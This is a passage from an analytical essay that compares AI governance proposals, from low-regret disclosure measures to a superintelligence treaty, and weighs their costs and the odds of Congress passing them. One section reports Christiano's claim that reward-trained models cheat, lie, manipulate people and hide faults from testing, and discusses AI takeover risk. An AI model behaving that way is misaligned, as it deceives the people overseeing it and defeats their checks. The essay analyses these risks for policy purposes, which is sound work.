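Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. On those figures, the deal has a 4 to 17 per cent chance of both happening and avoiding catastrophe. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the individual authors' odds as 3 to 15 per cent and adds their estimate that the agreement would have a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs.

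That is a good objection to relying on Plan A, but a weaker one to taking its first steps. Kokotajlo's list of smaller measures includes chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government, which would help with other plans too. It also includes a rule that companies devote 80 per cent of their computing power to customers and 20 per cent to research and development. That would be a severe restriction, because it would reverse the present balance.

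The AI Futures Project had earlier tried something closer to a robust package. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, it looked for measures that would help under four different plans, of which it considered an international deal the least likely.

### What agreement between the lists proves

The next table compares five sets of proposals. Narayanan and Kapoor's come from their essays on AI as normal technology. A dash means that a measure is not among the main proposals.

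| Measure | Fist and colleagues | Winter and Bullock | Sarma and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosure | Yes | Yes | Voluntary | Yes | Almost total |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber and pandemic defences | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly |
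| Verification technology | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Control of chip supply | Against China | – | – | – | Jointly with China |
| Power and data centres | Yes | – | Steady investment | – | Under the deal |
| International cooperation | Talks | With allies | Forums | Yes | Binding deal |
| Strict limits on development | Only past a threshold | Not yet | Only if AI is near | No | Yes |

All five lists recommend company disclosure, expertise in government and some international cooperation, even though their authors disagree completely about takeoff. This agreement looks like strong evidence for those measures, but it would be stronger if the authors had worked separately. Sarma and colleagues thank both Kokotajlo and Narayanan for feedback. They also say that language models drafted most of their report under the researchers' direction, and such models learn from much the same published proposals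 that everyone else reads.

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much independence matters. Suppose that a valuable measure has a 90 per cent chance of appearing on any one list, and a useless but popular measure has a 60 per cent chance. Someone who initially thinks a measure is equally likely to be either, and then finds it on five independent lists, should be 88 per cent sure that it is valuable. If the five lists all follow a single source, they should be only 60 per cent sure.

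Authors also have reasons to include cheap and popular measures. A modest proposal makes the rest of a list look reasonable, and few readers will object to a government knowing more about AI. Even OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* supports a national framework, a stronger CAISI and a plan for resilience. When a company endorses the body that would test its products, it can probably afford the testing, but the endorsement is little evidence of whether the testing would stop a disaster.

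Still, agreement of this kind is quite good evidence that a measure does little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor have strong reason to notice a policy that would damage a world where AI develops slowly, and Kokotajlo has strong reason to notice one that would make a fast takeoff worse. If neither side objects to whistleblower protection, it would probably do little harm in either scenario, but their agreement doesn't show that it would do much good.

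Some of the agreement is only in the wording. Fist and colleagues want the law to require disclosure only on matters such as risk management and incidents, and they reject a legal duty to publish information about general AI progress. Plan A would have companies publish almost everything about how they train models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that people could then learn which practices are dangerous and stop them. The table lists both proposals as disclosure, but companies would find Plan A far more disruptive.

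### Too weak for the worst future

People who expect a dangerous takeoff soon make a more serious objection, that measures chosen for doing no harm cannot do enough good. In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, with AI systems in charge and people no longer able to stop them. He thought the chance would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped it would be much lower in practice, but expected it to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

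Christiano starts his argument with training, where developers reward models for high scores and models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

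If he is right, the most popular measures are vulnerable because disclosure, testing and expertise all produce information, which a model can make wrong by hiding its faults. Kokotajlo, making a similar point to Rodriguez and Cox, says some failures might become apparent only when it is too late to correct them. He thinks solving such problems will take far longer than a few months, and he wants more time, which testing cannot provide.

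Suppose the chance of takeover is 50 per cent, a low-regret package would reduce it to 45 per cent, and a slowdown would reduce it to 25 per cent. The package is well worth having, but a government that stops there misses a further reduction of 20 percentage points. Christiano did not estimate how much each remedy would achieve, and he said that any number for the overall risk is a personal judgement. A reader who puts the risk at 2 per cent instead of 50 would find the package much closer to adequate.

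Others want to prohibit superintelligence by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers could build it safely. It also describes stages leading up to the full agreement. Supporters accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think racing is more dangerous.

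Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for a ban. He says export controls and pre-release testing treat AI as a weapon that people control, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. He says a ban is enforceable for now because so few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and because data centres are visible by satellite. He thinks waiting is risky too, because better algorithms and smaller hardware may soon make monitoring impossible.

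Miotti points out that people also called nuclear non-proliferation unrealistic, and that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because several more countries have built nuclear weapons since then, and a single superintelligence might be enough to cause disaster. Arms agreements also tend to expire. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

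Some critics consider even Plan A too weak. In a discussion of the scenario, one commenter argued that researchers who were still free to publish might find an algorithm so efficient that controls on large data centres would no longer matter. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that Plan A already includes measures to slow progress in algorithms. He conceded that "Plan S", a stricter alternative in the same document, might be better.

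In a late and slow takeoff, a treaty could delay medicines for decades with little benefit, so it clearly fails the no-regret test. But Christiano's complaint does not depend on a treaty passing that test. A government that shares his estimate should seek a slowdown first and use the low-regret package to support it, because inspectors, chip records and expert staff would make a slowdown easier to enforce. A government that thinks the danger is remote can keep the slowdown in reserve. Either way, ministers should not spend so much time on easy announcements that they have too little left for a difficult negotiation.

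### Too heavy in total

A critic of regulation can make the opposite complaint, that many harmless steps add up to a heavy burden. Fist and colleagues anticipate part of this complaint. Only one of their 23 recommendations, the transparency law, would mainly impose new legal duties on AI developers, and several others would remove rules that delay power lines and data centres.

However, they apply the criterion about misuse to measures one at a time. Together, their proposals would place CAISI staff inside the leading companies, register sales of American AI chips, let officials check where the chips are, develop devices that reveal what the chips are doing, and define thresholds for unacceptable risk. Although no single measure would let a government decide who may train a model, a government with all of them would have most of what it needs to do so.

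The risk of misuse also accumulates. If each of 23 measures had an independent 5 per cent chance of serious misuse, the chance that at least one would be seriously misused is 1 − 0.95²³, or about 69 per cent. Real measures differ greatly in this risk. A disease-detection budget would be hard to use for oppression, but the chip registry deserves closer scrutiny as part of a package than it would alone.

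A legislature could reduce the danger by keeping the registry and the monitoring data in separate agencies and giving each coercive power an expiry date. The technical staff should remain in place after those powers expire, because otherwise nobody would be doing the work if a takeoff came in the 2050s.

The two complaints are compatible, because the same package may be too weak if takeoff is soon and fast and too burdensome if it is late and slow. Adding more harmless items increases the burden without doing much to fix the weakness.

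### What Congress might pass

Eight of the 23 recommendations name Congress in their titles. In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast about the new Congress, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If they all support a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take eleven Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

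Wiblin thinks the first hurdle is probably manageable. He cites polling that found four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if they slow development. He considers the second hurdle very hard for any strong bill to clear, but sees four ways around it.

- Congress could pass measures that both parties already like. He expects support for protecting model weights, tightening export controls and stopping chip smuggling. There may also be large majorities for whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and "kill switches".
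- It could attach measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Proper funding for CAISI is his main candidate.
- Senators could question or reject nominees for posts that deal with AI.
- Committees could hold hearings and make company staff answer under oath, for example about which models they are training and which safety tests they have not published.

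These are an advocate's estimates, and public support does not guarantee that a bill will get a vote. Ease of passage is also a poor guide to whether a measure is no-regret. By these estimates, export controls are among the measures most likely to win votes from both parties, but they are also among the most disputed on the list because they could intensify the AI race. Wiblin favours them partly because he thinks they would strengthen America's position in negotiating a treaty with China.

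Hearings look better on the five checks than their reputation suggests. They cost almost nothing, need no presidential signature and can begin within weeks of the start of the new session. Their main drawback is that a company can be evasive, a committee can care more about publicity than answers, and senators without technical staff may not notice a misleading answer.

Wiblin does not think the four routes are enough. He wants companies to slow down while their models are around human level, and guesses that Congress will not require this until another incident shocks people at least as much as the Hugging Face attack did. After such an incident, legislators who know little about AI would write rules for an angry public, and some might see interfering with the companies as a benefit in itself. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now. Almost any package has enough in reserve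 for a few lawyers to do this. The draft should limit the powers it creates, since nobody is likely to add limits in the week after a disaster.
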